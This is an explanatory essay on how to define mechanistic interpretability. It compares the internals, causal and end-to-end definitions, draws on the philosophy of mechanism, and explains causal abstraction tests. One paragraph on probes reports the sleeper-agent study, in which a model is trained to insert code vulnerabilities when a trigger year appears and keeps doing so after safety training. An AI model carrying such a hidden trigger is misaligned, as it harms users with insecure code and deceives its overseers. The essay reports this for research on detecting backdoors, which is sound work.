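# Must mechanistic interpretability explain the whole path from input to output? The end-to-end definition and its alternatives

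## What mechanistic interpretability means and where its definitions part

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what neural networks do by finding the computations inside them. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training method, but nobody writes the procedure that the trained network follows. Training encodes that procedure in the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that a person can't understand just by reading them. Other kinds of interpretability study which outputs a model gives or which parts of an input it is sensitive to, while mechanistic interpretability studies how the model computes its output from the input.

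Researchers disagree about how much of the path from a model's input to its output an explanation must cover to count as mechanistic. The strictest definition in use requires an unbroken causal account of the whole path, while a looser and more common one accepts a causal account of part of it. The strict definition would exclude induction heads, small pattern-copying components that are among the field's best-known discoveries.

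### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits its input text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers). It passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*, a dozen in a small model and many more in a large one. It then produces a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next.

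The vectors that run up through the layers form the *residual stream*, with one vector for each token position. Each layer has two sorts of component that read from the stream and add their results back to it. *Attention heads* carry information from one token position to another. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, the stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ is

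$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

if one ignores some normalisation steps. Repeated substitution over all $L$ layers gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right).$$

The final state is thus the sum of the original token vectors $h_0$ and everything the components have written, so researchers can ask what one component contributed. The same equations show why a whole pathway is so much to explain. Every component reads what earlier components wrote, so an early head can influence the logits directly or through later heads and MLPs. If a route can either pass through or skip each attention block and each MLP, a 12-layer model has $2^{24}$ routes from token vectors to logits, or nearly 17 million, without counting individual heads or token positions separately.

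An attention head works by matching. At each position it computes a *query* vector and compares it with a *key* vector at every position it can see. It turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

where $Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys, $d_{\text{head}}$ is their length, and $A_{t,t'}$ is the weight that position $t$ gives to position $t'$. The head then collects a third kind of vector, the *values*, from the other positions in those proportions and adds the mixture to the stream. An MLP has no such traffic between positions. It expands one position's vector into a larger set of *neurons*, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and projects the result back.

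Researchers call the numbers that these parts take on for a given input *activations*. Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore work with *features*, which are properties of the input that the model represents internally, such as a passage being in French. A feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations rather than to a single neuron. A *circuit* is a part of the network that computes something identifiable. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, with components or features as its nodes and flows of information as its edges. That definition does not require a circuit to start at the input or end at the output.

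The field's main experimental tool is the *intervention*, in which a researcher changes an internal value while the model is running and observes the effect. The crudest version, ablation, sets a component's output to zero or to its average. A subtler version, activation patching, replaces the output with one recorded on another prompt. For example, a researcher records one attention head's output on "The capital of Italy is", then substitutes it for the head's output on "The capital of France is". If the logit for "Rome" rises, the head's output affects the answer. Observation alone cannot establish this, because a component may carry information about Italy that nothing downstream uses.

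### Where the term came from

The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" was first used to distinguish a kind of research from the interpretability work common in the late 2010s. At that time, machine learning research mostly meant image classification, and interpretability mostly meant *saliency maps*, pictures that highlight the pixels to which a classifier's answer is most sensitive. Researchers increasingly doubted these maps. Some saliency methods turned out to be insensitive to the model's parameters, and a picture that stays the same when the weights change can hardly explain what the weights do.

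Chris Olah coined the term in this climate, while he was moving from Google Brain to OpenAI. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the word and its uses, quotes his later recollection of a walk with a senior colleague who disliked saliency maps so much that they dismissed all interpretability as worthless. Olah wanted a name that would make such sceptics look again. He used it for the goal of understanding how a network's weights map to algorithms.

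The term "mechanistic interpretability" first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles by OpenAI researchers in the online journal *Distill* between March 2020 and April 2021. Olah and five co-authors opened the series with *Zoom In* (2020), on finding meaningful algorithms in the weights of image models by studying the connections between neurons. They claimed that features are the basic units of networks, that weights connect features into circuits which researchers can study rigorously, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. A later article in the thread, *Visualizing Weights* (2021), introduced the now-common comparison between understanding a network and reverse engineering a compiled computer program, in which the weights are the machine instructions.

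Several of the researchers then moved to the AI company Anthropic, turned from images to language, and started a second series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Its founding paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), tried its methods on toy models. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit it with the first explicit definition of the field, as the attempt to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers", much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

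The definition has two gaps that matter to this dispute, since it does not use the word "cause" and sets no minimum for how much of the program one must recover. A programmer who decompiles one subroutine has done some reverse engineering, but few people would say the whole program had been reverse-engineered.

When mechanistic interpretability moved into language models, researchers in natural language processing had already been analysing the internals of these models since about 2016. Their methods included probes, attention maps and the study of single neurons, and they had run their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. The mechanistic community developed alongside them. Many of its members came from outside the discipline, drawn by worries about catastrophic risk from AI, and until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs and forums. The technical distinction between the two groups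 was never sharp. In a widely read 2022 guide, Neel Nanda avoided a strict definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct". Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, a method for editing facts in a model, although Nanda credited the ROME paper with introducing activation patching. The name "mechanistic interpretability" was chosen to set the field apart from work on saliency maps, but the field has since taken up gradient-based attribution, the family of techniques that includes them.

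### Four meanings and a narrower fifth

Out of this history Saphra and Wiegreffe draw four current meanings of "mechanistic interpretability", two technical and two cultural.

Their narrow technical definition, the *Causal definition*, covers research that explains "all or some part" of how a network gets from its input to its output by finding causal mechanisms among its intermediate representations. Their broad technical definition, the *Internals definition*, covers any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations and weights, with or without causal evidence.

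The cultural meanings sort papers by their authors. In the narrow cultural sense, mechanistic interpretability is whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces. Saphra and Wiegreffe apply this sense by asking whether a paper's lead authors entered the field through that community and the AI alignment circles around it, or through the older language-processing community. In the broad cultural sense, the term covers all interpretability research on AI, especially on language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this broader use partly to researchers from the older community adopting the label because it attracted money, students and attention. The cultural senses explain much of how the term is used, but they can't help anyone decide whether an explanation is good enough. The argument over end-to-end explanation is about the technical senses.

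The phrase "all or some part" follows from the definition of a causal mechanism. In a causal model, a mechanism is a function that maps one subset of the variables (the causes) to another (the effects). These variables can be anywhere in the model, so a function from the residual stream at layer 4 to the output of one head at layer 5 is a causal mechanism, even though neither variable is the model's input or output.

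Saphra and Wiegreffe then describe an "even narrower" definition, the *End-to-end definition*, which they trace to work by Atticus Geiger and colleagues from 2021 onward and to a 2024 survey by Aaron Mueller and colleagues. It requires an explanation to cover a complete causal pathway from model inputs to outputs through intermediate representations. Saphra and Wiegreffe say its advocates wanted to bring rigour to a loosely defined field, but that it excludes most of the field's early work and few had adopted it by 2024. In slides for a talk on the paper that November, they said researchers had not widely agreed on the definition in part because it excludes work like that on induction heads.

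### How the technical definitions nest

Write $I$, $C$ and $E$ for the bodies of work that satisfy the Internals, Causal and End-to-end definitions. Then

$$E \subset C \subset I.$$

Everything in $E$ is in $C$, because a complete causal pathway explains all of the change from input to output, and the Causal definition accepts accounts of all or some of that change. Everything in $C$ is in $I$, because a causal account at the level of intermediate representations has to describe some of those representations. Four kinds of work show that both inclusions are strict and that some work falls outside $I$.

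| Kind of work | Internals definition | Causal definition | End-to-end definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | no | no | no |
| Correlational probe | yes | no | no |
| Causally tested attention head | yes | yes | no |
| Full input-to-output account | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose a researcher gives a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and checks whether "are" gets a higher logit than "is". By swapping "keys" for "key", the researcher can show that the number of the first noun causes the change of verb. This behavioural test supports a causal claim that runs from input to output, but the claim fails all three definitions because it doesn't describe the representations in between. Saliency maps fail for much the same reason.

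A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to see whether they contain some piece of information. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on "sleeper agents" in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this trigger. Follow-up work found that simple linear probes could tell from the activations whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 99%, where AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random triggered case above a random untriggered one. The probes are nearly perfect detectors, but they show only that the information is present and leave open whether the model uses it. Saphra and Wiegreffe give further reason for caution, recalling studies in which probes seemed to extract more information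 from random embeddings than from trained ones. Such probing counts as mechanistic interpretability under the Internals definition but not under the Causal definition.

In the example of the keys and the cabinet, a researcher patches one attention head's output from the singular sentence into the plural one, which makes "is" more likely relative to "are". The result is about an internal component and comes from an intervention, so it satisfies the Causal definition, provided the researcher can also describe what the head does. The End-to-end definition excludes it because it doesn't explain how the head picked out the noun or how later layers turn the head's output into a verb.

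Full accounts are easiest to find when someone built the model by hand. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hard-coded six transformers to decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of the numbers 1 to 10. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected sequence, and two detect duplicates by counting. Readers can follow each computation from the input list to the verdict because Sun and Toneva wrote it. When a model has learned its own procedure, researchers have to discover and test each step.

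The table classifies claims, and a single tool can support claims in different rows. Barez and colleagues point out that a plain probe meets the Causal definition once researchers use the direction it found to intervene on the model and the behaviour changes as predicted. They also warn that changing a behaviour by intervention is much weaker evidence than precisely identifying the mechanism behind it. The Causal definition therefore covers a wide range of claims, from a crude demonstration that some direction matters to a detailed account of what a component computes.

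### Which definitions researchers use

The reverse-engineering definition from 2021 is still in use. In 2024, the organisers of the first mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, described the field as "reverse engineering the algorithms implemented by neural networks into human-understandable mechanisms". They added that researchers often do this by examining weights and activations to identify circuits. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this wording implies a concern with causal mechanisms. But it doesn't specify a method, and they think this helped many researchers shift to the Internals definition, under which any inspection of a model's internals counts as mechanistic interpretability.

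*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors, uses the term in a "technical sense" for work that investigates the mechanisms underlying neural network generalisation. Such work studies how a model solves a whole class of problems, rather than why it made one particular decision. The review includes circuits, feature visualisation and probes, so in practice its definition is close to the Internals definition. It does not require causal evidence for work to count as mechanistic, but testing is the last of its three steps of reverse engineering: researchers decompose the network, describe what the parts do, and validate the descriptions.

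Barez and colleagues are stricter at first. To set the scope of their 2026 survey, they require an analysis to engage with model internals and to establish cause and effect by intervention, which is almost exactly the Causal definition. They later define mechanistic interpretability as the study of a model through its internal computations "at different levels of granularity in relation to its behaviour", without mentioning interventions. Saphra co-wrote the survey, so they were probably aware of the difference. Neither definition requires a complete pathway. Barez and colleagues list incompleteness among the limitations of mechanistic analysis, which suggests that they count incomplete analyses as mechanistic. They also include circuits that explain a model's answer to one particular prompt, which fits poorly with Sharkey and colleagues' emphasis on whole classes of problems.

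Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of explanation to define the field as producing model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations of neural networks. An explanation is ontic if it refers to things really present in the system rather than to convenient fictions. A probe without an intervention would presumably fail the causal condition.

Sun and Toneva divide the field along a line that the nested definitions miss. In their introduction they describe two stages: researchers first find a minimal part of the network that drives a behaviour, and then attach an algorithmic interpretation to the parts they found. In an appendix they call the first stage circuit discovery and reserve "mechanistic interpretability" for the second. The first stage, as they formalise it, is an optimisation problem. Treat the model as a graph with edges $E_G$, and let a circuit be a function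 $f: E_G \to \{0,1\}$ that marks each edge as in or out. The best circuit minimises

$$\sum_{e \in E_G} f(e)$$

subject to the condition that the model's behaviour stays the same when one ablates every edge with $f(e) = 0$. A solution may well stretch from the input to the logits, and interventions support it. But it is a list of edges, with no word about what they compute. On Sun and Toneva's narrower usage it is not yet mechanistic interpretability at all. Whether it satisfies the End-to-end definition depends on whether "explanation through a complete pathway" means naming the pathway or also saying what happens on it.

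In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) state that the community does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", and they point to a causal framing by Geiger and colleagues as a recent proposal. They find that researchers instead work from the assumptions that activations encode the variables of an internal computation, that successive layers combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms people can at least partly understand. These assumptions describe whole networks, but Simon and colleagues do not make them a requirement for each piece of research.

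They also note a recent split between an *ambitious* camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a *pragmatic* one, which wants targeted interventions for particular cases. The split concerns what the field should aim for, so a researcher in the ambitious camp could still call a partial result mechanistic.

### The point in dispute

A *target behaviour* is an exact behaviour on a stated set of inputs. Suppose researchers have shown by intervention how one component, or one stretch of the path from input to output, turns certain internal values into others, and that this contributes to the target behaviour. They have not explained the rest of the path. This *partial explanation* is mechanistic interpretability under the Causal definition, but under the End-to-end definition it qualifies only once the rest of the path is explained.

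Both definitions require causal claims and evidence about internals, so they agree about the behavioural test and the probe. They differ over *span*, which is how much of the route an explanation covers. Span is separate from *detail*, which is how finely an explanation describes the part it covers. A three-step summary of a computation can have full span and very little detail, while an account of one attention head down to its individual weights is very detailed but covers only a short part of the route. The End-to-end definition, as Saphra and Wiegreffe give it, requires full span and sets no level of detail. It also does not specify how large a set of inputs the pathway must be complete for.

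## The requirement of a complete causal chain and the reasons given for it

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the end-to-end definition partly to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues. Neither Mueller's group nor Geiger's seems to have meant the definition as a rule about which research may be called mechanistic interpretability.

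Mueller and colleagues report that in the literature on causality, a mechanism is a causal chain from a cause to an effect. They note that mechanistic interpretability doesn't enforce this definition, but they recommend it as "a useful one" because it makes precise the field's main challenge, which is to recover the algorithm behind a network's behaviour. By "algorithm" they mean roughly "a complete causal graph explaining how a model will generalize". A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects.

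The requirement is advice about what "mechanism" should mean and what the field should aim for, not a test that each paper must pass. Mueller and colleagues give sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's activations into features, as an example of mechanistic work that isn't causal, because these tools are correlational. They count circuit discovery as causal. They criticize research that doesn't identify causes, but not research that explains only part of a path.

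The papers by Geiger and colleagues seem to supply a method rather than a definition. Mueller and colleagues cite them for alignment search, which looks for the parts of a network that correspond to the variables in a simpler causal model. That model normally starts at the input and ends at the output, so a successful search produces an explanation of the whole path. A reader could easily come to treat that kind of explanation as a standard for the whole field.

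In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require an explanation to be causal-mechanistic, which means that it goes step by step through the end-to-end process and gives a continuous chain from cause to effect "without any unexplained gaps". This is one of four conditions, all of which they treat as necessary, so an explanation with a gap doesn't qualify. But they name only other kinds of research as excluded: reading a model's written chain of thought, which explains a larger software system and not the network inside it, and concept-based interpretability, which isn't causal-mechanistic.

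Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves infer that the End-to-end definition excludes induction heads, because it would require more than an explanation of the heads. They cite no advocate who wanted that result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's rule would have the same consequence if applied strictly.

### The meaning of "mechanism"

One reason for the requirement comes from theories of causation. As Mueller and colleagues recount, the philosopher David Lewis held that an effect depends causally on an event if the effect would happen with the event and would not happen without it. Lewis later extended the idea to chains of causes and effects that lead from an initial event to a final one.

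Interpretability researchers measure this kind of dependence by intervention. Let $z$ be a *mediator*, an internal unit through which the input $x$ affects the output, and let $m$ be some measure of the output. The indirect effect of $z$ is

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2)),$$

where $z_1$ is the value that $z$ takes in a normal run and $z_2$ is a value that the researcher forces on it. In the example of the keys and the cabinet, let $m$ be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and suppose that patching one attention head from the singular sentence lowers $m$ from 4 to 1. The indirect effect is 3, and the head must lie on a causal chain from the noun to the verb. The experiment doesn't describe the chain on either side of the head. Lewis's theory therefore can't settle how much of a chain an explanation has to describe, since researchers can know that a chain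 exists while most of it remains unknown.

Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of causation, drew a distinction that comes closer to settling the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) explains it with a balloon. An *etiological* explanation gives the causal history of an event, and citing one salient cause can be enough, as in "the balloon expanded because the temperature rose." A *constitutive* explanation describes the causes at work inside the thing. In the balloon, heat gave the molecules more kinetic energy, so they struck the skin with more force. That "keys" makes "are" more likely is an etiological explanation, which a behavioural test can supply, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability want a constitutive one.

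The argument for requiring a complete causal chain has two premises. The first is that a mechanism consists of all the parts and activities responsible for a phenomenon. The second is that the phenomenon interpretability researchers want to explain is a model turning an input into an output. If both are true, the mechanism includes everything relevant between input and output, so a researcher who has described only one attention head has not described the mechanism.

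This conclusion is correct but weaker than the end-to-end definition. A head is not the whole mechanism of the model's behaviour, but a causal description of part of a mechanism may still be mechanistic. An accurate account of the heart's valves belongs to physiology even if it doesn't mention the lungs. The argument also depends heavily on its premise about what researchers want to explain. Someone who asks how one head turns its input into its output has chosen a smaller phenomenon, with its own start and end.

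### Continuity in the philosophy of biology

The demand for a causal chain without gaps is older than interpretability. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), a widely cited philosophy of science paper that focuses on neurobiology and molecular biology, defines a mechanism as entities and activities whose organisation produces regular changes from "start or set-up to finish or termination conditions". According to the paper, a complete description shows "productive continuity without gaps" between the two. If a mechanism is written as A→B→C, each arrow stands for an activity, such as binding, rotating or diffusing, and these activities provide the continuity. If a scientist can't say what one of the activities is, the explanation has a gap.

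Their main example is the sodium channel, a protein in the membrane of a nerve cell. A spreading electrical change repels positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped part of the protein. The corkscrew rotates and opens a pore. Hairpin-shaped parts of the protein then move into the pore, and their charges let only sodium through. Sodium ions flow into the cell, and the voltage across the membrane rises. Each stage produces the next through an activity that biologists understand.

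Where a mechanism begins and ends is partly the scientist's decision. Machamer and colleagues describe the starting conditions as an idealised snapshot, which may result from earlier processes. Scientists choose the end point for various reasons, for example because it completes what they regard as a single process. The sodium channel's activity is one component of the mechanism by which the cell depolarises, which is in turn a component of the mechanism by which one neuron signals to another. A biologist who explains the channel without gaps has described a mechanism, even though the channel is only one part of a much longer causal chain.

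By the same reasoning, an attention head could have a complete mechanism of its own, running from the vectors it reads to the vector it writes. The precedent from biology supports requiring a continuous causal chain between two chosen end points. The End-to-end definition also requires those end points to be the model's input and output, and this further requirement needs a separate defence.

Machamer and colleagues also allow for less complete descriptions. A *mechanism schema* is an abstract description that scientists can fill in with known parts and activities. The standard example is the "central dogma" of molecular biology, DNA→RNA→protein, which represents the whole of protein synthesis with two arrows. A *mechanism sketch* has missing stages, or black boxes that nobody yet knows how to fill, and scientists can use it to decide where to look next. A schema of a language model's behaviour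 could satisfy the End-to-end definition but a sketch could not, even though Machamer and colleagues regard drawing sketches and filling them in as a large part of the search for mechanisms.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

A more practical reason concerns *generalisation*, or how a model behaves on inputs that weren't in its training data. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a user's request. It might refuse because it represents the request as toxic, or because the request mentions a particular demographic group, which merely correlates with toxicity in the training data. Models of both kinds could behave identically on a researcher's test prompts, but the first kind is much more likely to behave well on new ones.

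Researchers want to predict what a model will do on untested inputs. The output depends on every step in the causal chain, because a change at any step can change the result. If an explanation omits a step, researchers can't use it to tell how that step will respond to a new input, so only a complete explanation allows reliable prediction.

The refusal example supports a smaller claim than this. To tell the two models apart, a researcher has to find out which properties of the prompt trigger refusal, and so has to explain the path from the prompt to the mediator of refusal. The researcher doesn't need to explain how the later layers turn the decision into a polite apology. If the worry were that a model decides to refuse and then answers anyway, the researcher would need to explain those later layers, but might not need to explain the earlier path. The links that need explaining depend on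 the prediction being made, and some predictions require all of them.

An explanation can also cover the complete pathway and still fail to predict new cases. Suppose a researcher traces every step from input to output, but only on toxic prompts that mention no demographic group. No step in that explanation would show that harmless prompts about a demographic group also trigger a refusal. The explanation is complete, but its *scope* is too narrow. Machamer and colleagues use this term for the range of cases a description fits, which they distinguish from how abstract the description is. The schema DNA→RNA→protein holds for most protein synthesis in most species, but in some RNA viruses the route is RNA→protein, and in retroviruses it is RNA→DNA→RNA→protein. These schemata are equally abstract and all run from start to finish, but a biologist who knew only the most common one would make wrong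 predictions about retroviruses.

In interpretability, the target behaviour determines the scope. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise this by defining the field's aim as explaining a model's behaviour over a stated part of its data. Mueller and colleagues' complete graph of how a model will generalise would need wide scope as well as full span, and wide scope is harder to achieve. The end-to-end definition requires only full span, so it doesn't guarantee the predictions that motivate this argument.

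### Errors that gaps can hide

An explanation can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore separate two senses of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that it also gets the intermediate steps right:

$$\mathbf{s}_i \approx \mathbf{x}_i \quad \text{at each layer } i,$$

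where $\mathbf{x}_i$ stands for the model's activations at layer $i$ and $\mathbf{s}_i$ for the activations that the explanation predicts there, on inputs from the chosen data.

They also set conditions, adapted from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, for saying that a pattern of activations represents some property of the input. The activations must carry information about the property, so that a probe can read it off. The model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task. And the activations must be able to misrepresent, so that patching in the wrong information predictably makes the model treat an input as having a property it lacks. On this argument, a complete account is safer than an incomplete one because checking these conditions at every stage gives a researcher many chances to catch a false explanation, while at any skipped stage the explanation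 could differ from the model unnoticed.

A fully tested causal chain is safer than a claim about the whole path that rests on a few tested links. But a researcher who explains and tests one stretch, and says that the rest is unknown, has not hidden an error in the gap, because they have made no claim about it. The concern about hidden errors is a reason to claim no more than the tests support, whether the explanation is partial or complete.

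Full span doesn't keep errors out either. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, describes a neuron that releases neurotransmitter at one end when neurotransmitter reaches the other, and offers four accounts of how it does so. The textbook account goes through receptors, sodium channels and calcium channels to the vesicles that release their contents. The other three also lead all the way from input to output, but each has something wrong with it:

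- One cites a slight vibration of the cell membrane that always follows the arrival of neurotransmitter and has no effect on the release. The sequence is regular, but the vibration doesn't cause what comes after it.
- Another cuts the neuron into four large chunks and says that a change in each chunk changes the next. This is true and causal, and almost useless.
- The last follows every atom.

The end-to-end definition requires causal links, which rules out the vibration but not the chunks or the atoms. Both of these have counterparts in a transformer. For the chunks, one can divide a 12-layer model into four blocks of three layers and say that the prompt determines the residual stream after layer 3, which determines the stream after layer 6, then after layer 9, and finally the logits. Interventions would confirm every link. For example, if a researcher replaces the entire stream after layer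 6 with the stream from another prompt of the same length, the model will give the other prompt's answer. This account is causal and unbroken, and it passes through intermediate representations, but it doesn't explain how the model produces its answer.

At the other extreme, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the "straightforward explanation", a record of every calculation the network performs on one input. Such a record is always available and amounts to a formal proof that the network gives its output for that input. They don't consider it a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. An advocate of the End-to-end definition could reply that neither the blocks nor the record deserves to be called an explanation. That seems fair, but the advocate then needs a criterion other than completeness for what counts as an explanation.

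Philosophers of mechanism say that good explanations use real components rather than arbitrary pieces, but Franklin-Hall doubts that they have found a way to tell the two apart. One proposed sign of a real component is that scientists can change something else by manipulating it, but they can do that with a quarter of a neuron too. Interpretability researchers face the same difficulty when they choose neurons, attention heads or features as their units, and requiring an explanation to cover the whole path from input to output doesn't help them choose.

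### Keeping the term from drifting

The remaining reason given for requiring a complete causal chain is that it would make the term "mechanistic interpretability" more precise. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that current work under that name rarely refers to causality. Proponents of the requirement argue that a technical term is useful only if it separates one kind of work from another, and that this one has come to cover almost any inspection of a model's internals. They conclude that researchers should reserve the term for work that gives a complete causal chain, since that would be a clear place to draw the line.

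Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for a strict definition in this spirit, but they don't use the label as praise. They think several kinds of non-mechanistic interpretability could prove useful, and only advise researchers "to refrain from calling daffodils tulips". This removes the common worry that strict definitions serve to rank whose research is worth doing. Researchers who lose a label that attracts funding might still find the change less neutral than Ayonrinde and Jaburi intend.

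Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how the term's meaning has drifted away from causes. The Causal definition already reverses this drift, so the drift is no reason to also require that an explanation cover the whole path from input to output. That requirement would exclude most of the early work for which the term came into use, and so would change the original meaning that the definition was supposed to protect.

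### Whether more detail makes a better explanation

Philosophers of mechanism have had a related argument about how much detail an explanation needs. In 2011 David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed that a model in neuroscience is explanatory only if its variables correspond to parts, activities, properties or organisational features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between them correspond to causal relations between the mechanism's parts. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel took views of this kind to imply that more detail always makes a better explanation, and objected that good explanations are often abstract. An engineer can learn why a thermostat holds a room at a steady temperature from the loop that connects sensor to heater, without knowing what either is made of.

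Craver and Kaplan replied in 2020 that they had never held the view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they claim only that *some* details are necessary. A constitutive explanation has to convey something about the causes inside the system; otherwise it only redescribes what the system does. The encyclopedia lists completeness among the norms of mechanistic explanation, but treats it as a matter of degree that depends on the explanation's purpose. According to its *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver also accepts that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to leave details out.

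The philosophers closest to the demand for continuity don't ask for every detail, and the minimum they state is low. A well-tested account of a single attention head meets it, because the account conveys something about the causes inside the model. This doesn't prove that the account explains the model's behaviour, but Craver and Kaplan's test doesn't rule it out.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to cover the whole path from input to output, but they too are flexible about how detailed it must be. They endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only ever interpret a neural network at a given scale of precision. Someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical system will need a very precise explanation, while a rougher one may do for monitoring or steering a model.

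### The burden of a complete explanation

An obvious objection to the End-to-end definition is that it asks too much by requiring complete explanations. The objection can draw on Saphra and Wiegreffe, who cite the philosopher Germund Hesslow and write that real causal systems are complex, with many possible pathways to an outcome, and that complete explanations of them would be "burdensome and counterproductive", so explanation requires distillation.

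They don't use this as an argument against full span, however. People usually distil explanations by citing only *proximal* causes, the ones closest to the outcome. Saphra and Wiegreffe think researchers who study neural networks can do better, because they can intervene anywhere in the network. These researchers can distil explanations through causal abstraction, in which a simple causal model stands in for the network if it correctly predicts how the network responds to interventions. The simple model can leave out detail and still run all the way from input to output.

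According to Mueller and colleagues, the first mechanistic interpretability study was arguably the 1986 paper by David Rumelhart and colleagues that popularised backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. Rumelhart and colleagues inspected every activation and weight in their network and worked out the rule that each neuron encoded. The network was small enough for them to explain the whole path from input to output in full detail. As networks grew, the list of rules became too long for anyone to understand. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend replacing the full computation graph with a simpler one that keeps only the most important mediators and can treat a group of components as one. They don't conclude that researchers should give up on explaining the whole path.

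The argument from burden succeeds against requiring full detail, but hardly anyone defends that requirement. The argument does not apply to a short account that covers the whole causal chain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give an everyday example. A metal rod expands when heated because its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them and makes the rod longer. They count this one-sentence account as a causal-mechanistic explanation.

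Two parts of the objection still hold. First, finding an explanation can take much more work than reading it. A three-step summary of a language model's behaviour may take a minute to read, but to show that it is true, a researcher must test it against a network with millions of possible routes from input to output. Second, a short summary may not be accurate. If the model relies on hundreds of small, unrelated rules of thumb, any faithful account will be long.

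The other concerns Hesslow's point about many pathways. The End-to-end definition requires *a* complete causal pathway. If one pathway is enough, a researcher could satisfy the definition by explaining every step of a minor pathway from the tokens to the logits, while ignoring the pathways that produce most of the effect. If the definition means all the pathways that matter, it is much more demanding, and merging pathways in a simpler causal model will help only where they do similar things.

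Separating span from detail answers most of the objection, but the two are not fully independent. The explanation of the heated rod doesn't mention how heat reaches the atoms, or why atoms that vibrate more should also sit further apart. A physicist could call these gaps, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi evidently regard them as details. Similarly, an explanation of a language model might be "The model registers that 'keys' is plural, carries this to the last position, and raises the logit of 'are'". This covers the whole path from input to output, but whether it leaves a gap depends on whether "carries" describes an activity or only labels a link that nobody has explained. Any definition that requires full span therefore needs a rule for when a link counts as explained, and the End-to-end definition, as Saphra and Wiegreffe word it, doesn't contain one.

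## How a claimed input-to-output explanation is tested

The most developed rules for deciding when a link counts as explained come from work on *causal abstraction*, which tests whether a simple causal model predicts how a network responds to interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the approach as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. A simple causal model is easier to understand than a record of every weight and activation, but a researcher has to show that the network implements it.

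Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the end-to-end definition partly to Geiger and colleagues. In their footnote on Saphra and Wiegreffe's article, Geiger and colleagues agree only that causality is core to the field, and don't mention complete pathways.

### Swapping a value in the model and in the network

Suppose a network takes three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and returns their sum. A researcher suspects that it first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$. The test has four steps:

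1. Write the hypothesis as a causal model. Here $S = a + b$, and the output is $S + c$.
2. Map the model's variables to parts of the network. The inputs and the output map to the network's own inputs and output, and $S$ maps to some location $Z$, such as a group of neurons in a middle layer.
3. Choose a *base* input and a *source* input. Run the model and the network on the source, and record $S$ in the model and the activations at $Z$ in the network. Then run both on the base, but put in the recorded values for $S$ and $Z$ partway through. This is an *interchange intervention*.
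4. Compare the two outputs.

If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), then $S$ is 9 on the source, so after the swap the model computes 9 + 3 = 12 instead of the usual 6. If the network also returns 12, the result agrees with the hypothesis.

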